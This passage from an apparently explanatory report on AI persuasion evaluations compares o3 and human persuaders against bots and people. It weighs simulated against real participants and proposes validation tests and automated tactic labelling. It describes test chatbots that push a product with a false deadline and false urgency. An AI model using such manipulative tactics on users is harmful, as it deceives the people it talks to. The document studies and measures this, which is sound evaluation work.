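| Target | o3, hidden | Human, hidden | o3, revealed | Human, revealed |
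|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden condition, o3 did no better than chance against the bot and clearly worse than human persuaders did. Against human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, though its leads in the hidden condition weren't statistically significant. An evaluator who tested only the bot would have concluded that o3 was a poor persuader unless someone told it what its audience was thinking.

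The researchers also calculated what the bot would have chosen after o3's conversations with people. In the hidden condition with assigned values, those conversations persuaded people 51% of the time and would have persuaded the bot 2% of the time.

Judged by their assigned values, the people almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better, so the results don't show that they were gullible. One reason for the difference may be that the bot kept its first choice whenever two proposals looked equally good, while people could go along with the persuader without any apparent loss. People may also have volunteered information that the bot gave only when asked.

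The human samples were small, with only 23 games for o3 in the hidden condition of the third experiment. The researchers excluded many games in which the target's first choice didn't fit their values, so the results describe people who understood the task fairly well.

### Language models as participants

A language model playing the audience can be swayed by things that shouldn't persuade anyone, even though it seems more realistic than a rule-following bot. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared five leading models with a "naive" persuader that just repeated that a claim was true (or false) for four turns. When an ordinary language model played the target, the naive persuader came second out of six. In one conversation, it moved the target's belief by 89 points out of 100.

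The naive persuader came last against a different kind of target, which stored its beliefs as probabilities and updated them by fixed rules. The choice of simulated audience therefore changed which persuader looked most dangerous. The second target seems more sensible, but there is limited evidence that it resembles real people. An AI judge rated its conversations about as humanlike as real ones, but the target reproduced people's actual beliefs only slightly better than the ordinary model did.

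Simulated participants can also produce an accurate average for the wrong reasons. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recorded how 391 people in the UK changed their opinions after reading Reddit comments, then had six models simulate each person. When given people's real starting opinions, five of the six models showed no significant bias in their average final opinion.

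But the simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, and by smaller amounts. This is a particular problem for studying different audiences, because a simulation in which everyone changes a little can match the average of a group in which some people change a lot and others not at all. When the models also had to guess the starting opinions, all six failed. Descriptions of participants' demographics and personality made no consistent difference.

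### Can a model play a sceptic?

Several projects give simulated people different levels of vulnerability. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) uses five profiles, including a "gullible" person who defers to apparent experts and a "resilient" one who resists many kinds of pressure. Of the simulations described here, these profiles come closest to representing different levels of persuasion knowledge, though they describe personality more than knowledge. According to Shen and colleagues, the project did not measure belief change in real people. Yue and colleagues didn't test their vulnerable characters against live users either.

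A simulated sceptic's resistance to persuasion also depends on which model plays the role. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), some models in the sceptic's role hardly changed their beliefs, while others were easy to persuade. An evaluator could make a simulated audience look more resistant just by switching models.

Ignorance may be even harder to simulate than scepticism. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about sales tactics, and telling a model to play somebody who has never heard of false urgency doesn't remove what it has learned. Its portrayal is a guess about what such a person would miss. Until researchers compare simulated people with real people whose knowledge they have measured, differences between simulated knowledge groups are best treated as hypotheses.

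### A validation test

An evaluator can test simulated participants by having them repeat a published human experiment. Realistic answers alone don't show that a simulation can accurately estimate an intervention's effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as the predictions of simple regressions fitted to human data. But the models' errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors (roughly 9 points compared with 4).

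Across countries, the realism of the simulated answers was barely correlated with the accuracy of the estimated effects (a rank correlation of 0.10). Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. A simulation can describe the treated and control groups fairly well and still get the difference between them wrong.

A test for simulated knowledge groups could go as follows:

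1. Choose an experiment that measured participants' knowledge before the conversation or randomly assigned a lesson or warning. The results should be newer than the model's training data, so that it can't simply remember them.
2. Give each simulated participant a real participant's starting opinion and answers to the knowledge questions, along with any notice or lesson that person saw.
3. Simulate every arm, including the control group, with the same persuasive chatbot as in the original.
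4. Compare the average effect and the difference between the knowledge groups' effects with the human results, using limits set in advance.

Orchinik and Rand's experiments would suit a test of assigned knowledge because both used the same general warning about AI persuasion. An evaluator could adjust the simulation using the first experiment and test it on the second. The evaluator should compare warned and unwarned people, because the total change in opinion doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion in this design. The chatbot usually argued against a person's starting opinion, and people with extreme opinions may give more moderate answers the second time even if the chatbot didn't persuade them. The tutorial that Fan and colleagues tested would be a harder case because the simulation would have to reproduce what people learn in 15 minutes.

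An invented example shows why the fourth step needs both comparisons:

| | Effect, less knowledgeable | Effect, more knowledgeable | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 9 | 5 | 7 | −4 |
| Simulation A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Simulation B | 12 | 8 | 10 | −4 |

Simulation A gets the average exactly right but would wrongly suggest that knowledge makes no difference. Simulation B correctly shows how much less the chatbot affects knowledgeable people, although it exaggerates the chatbot's effect.

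The human experiment also has to be large enough to tell the two simulations apart. With 1,000 people and the same variation in answers as in the sample-size example, a measured difference of −4 would have a 95% interval from about −8.8 to 0.8, which includes simulation A's zero. Adding simulated participants wouldn't narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the human data. So evaluators will need unusually large experiments, or several similar ones combined, to validate simulated knowledge groups.

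### What to automate now

Simulations are already useful for deciding what to test on people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated participants reproduced the pattern of human effects in all three experiments on individuals and the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons between groups. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 economics experiments with 78% accuracy, although experiments on topics such as ethnicity and social norms were harder to predict. These 276 experiments came from well-known publications, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

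An evaluator with ten possible warnings and a budget for three could reasonably use simulations to help choose among them. The evaluator would be wise to pick one of the three at random from the warnings that the simulation ranked low, to check whether good warnings are being ruled out.

Simulated conversations can also reveal practical problems before any real person takes part. A few hundred might show that the chatbot refuses to promote the headphones, reveals its instructions, or drops its false deadline as soon as a user questions it. Because these findings are about the chatbot's behaviour, they are useful even if the simulated user isn't very realistic. But real users may say things that no simulated user said, so a small human pilot is still necessary.

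Automated labels are most useful for searching large numbers of transcripts for tactics. They can also show whether the chatbot used different tactics with knowledgeable participants than with others. If it used false urgency twice as often with one group, a gap between the groups' results may not be due to their knowledge alone.

People should check the labels on a random sample of transcripts, including some in which the labeling model found nothing, since checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed. The evaluator should report error rates separately for each knowledge group. If the labeling model misses more tactics in conversations with experts, perhaps because the chatbot words them more subtly, the chatbot will seem more honest with experts than it was.
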